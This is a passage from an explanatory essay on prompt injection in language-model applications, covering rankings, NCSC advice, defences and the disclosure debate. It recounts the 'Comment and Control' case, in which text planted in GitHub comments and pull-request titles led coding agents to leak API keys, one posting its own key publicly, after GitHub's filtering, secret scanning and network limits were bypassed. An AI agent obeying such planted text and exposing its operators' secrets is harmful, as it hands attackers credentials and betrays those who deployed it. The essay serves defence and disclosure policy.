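OWASP, a non-profit foundation, publishes widely used lists of software security risks. In the 2026 edition of its list for language-model applications, released on 3 August, OWASP (2026) puts prompt injection first. According to SC Media, disclosure of sensitive information comes second and "excessive agency" third. Excessive agency means giving a system more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs.

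Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time in a row, although few recorded incidents involved it. A deployer can use the ranking to check a test plan for obvious omissions, but not to estimate how likely each attack is.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies on what to expect from a defence against prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C (December 2025), warns against comparing the two attacks, as many security specialists do. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this with "parameterised queries", which send commands and data separately.

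A language model has no equivalent, so David C expects that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own. A company should limit what a tricked model can do. If the company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

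CaMeL and ROPE slightly complicate the comparison because both prevent a supplier's text from determining who receives an email, which is close to what parameterised queries do for a database. David C recommends this kind of fixed control around the model, but his argument still holds for the model's evaluation of the bids, which neither defence protects.

He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, the purchasing assistant would have to read the bids and the old contracts in separate sessions.

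The NCSC article warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. It also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker usually needs several tries and failed attempts can give early warning. Logging would not catch a supplier who practises on a copy of the assistant and sends the company only the finished text.

### Flaws in three coding agents

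No law described here requires a company to publish a prompt-injection flaw in its product. In a case from April 2026, the choice was left to the vendors. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on an attack he called "Comment and Control". It affected Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

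The agents ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks when something changes in a software project. An attacker only had to write somewhere open to outsiders, such as the title of a proposed change or a comment on a bug report. The software put this text into the agent's prompt, and the agent worked in an environment that held passwords and API keys. In Guan's account, reposted by ThreatCluster, Google's agent published its own API key on a public GitHub page, so the attacker did not need a server to receive it.

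GitHub had added three protections outside the model: it filtered the information available to the agent, scanned for passwords and keys, and restricted network access. Guan writes that he got past all three.

Google paid a bounty of $1,337. According to an unsigned page by securityv0 (2026), all three companies treated the flaws as product bugs, and none of the flaws received a CVE number, the type of public identifier that EchoLeak had. A bounty shows that a company took the report seriously, but customers still can't learn from it whether they were exposed or whether someone else had used the attack first.

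### The case for and against publishing

Security teams use CVE numbers to match known flaws with the software they run, so they can easily miss a flaw that has no number. This matters more for some of these agents than it did for EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers. Customers add tools such as Gemini CLI Action to their own automated tasks and can keep using an old version after a fix. They may also need to replace any key the agent could have revealed, because updating the software does not do that.

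Publication also warns other developers. If three competitors made the same mistake, others probably did too. David C recalls that SQL injection became rare only after a decade of break-ins led to safer defaults, and he fears that prompt injection will follow the same course.

But attackers also read disclosures. A fix may block the published wording but not a revised version, and Kurakin and colleagues found that an attacking model did much better when it could build on strategies that had already worked. A CVE number also leads readers to expect a specific defect that an update removes. Every current model sometimes follows injected instructions, so giving each successful wording its own number would fill the catalogue with entries that nobody could close.

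That last objection is weak in Guan's case. His attacks depended on particular design choices, such as giving an agent both strangers' comments and secret keys, and on gaps in GitHub's protections. Vendors can fix these flaws and assign them identifying numbers, as they do with other software flaws. The danger of helping attackers is a good reason to fix a flaw before announcing it and to leave out the attack text. Customers need to know which product and versions were affected, how the attacker's text got in, and which keys to replace, but they don't need the text itself.

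The pump company could face the same decision if its own tests uncovered a flaw. A mistake in its email permissions concerns only the company, which can correct it privately. But if the fault is in a connector that other companies also use, the connector's maker may not know about it until the pump company reports it.
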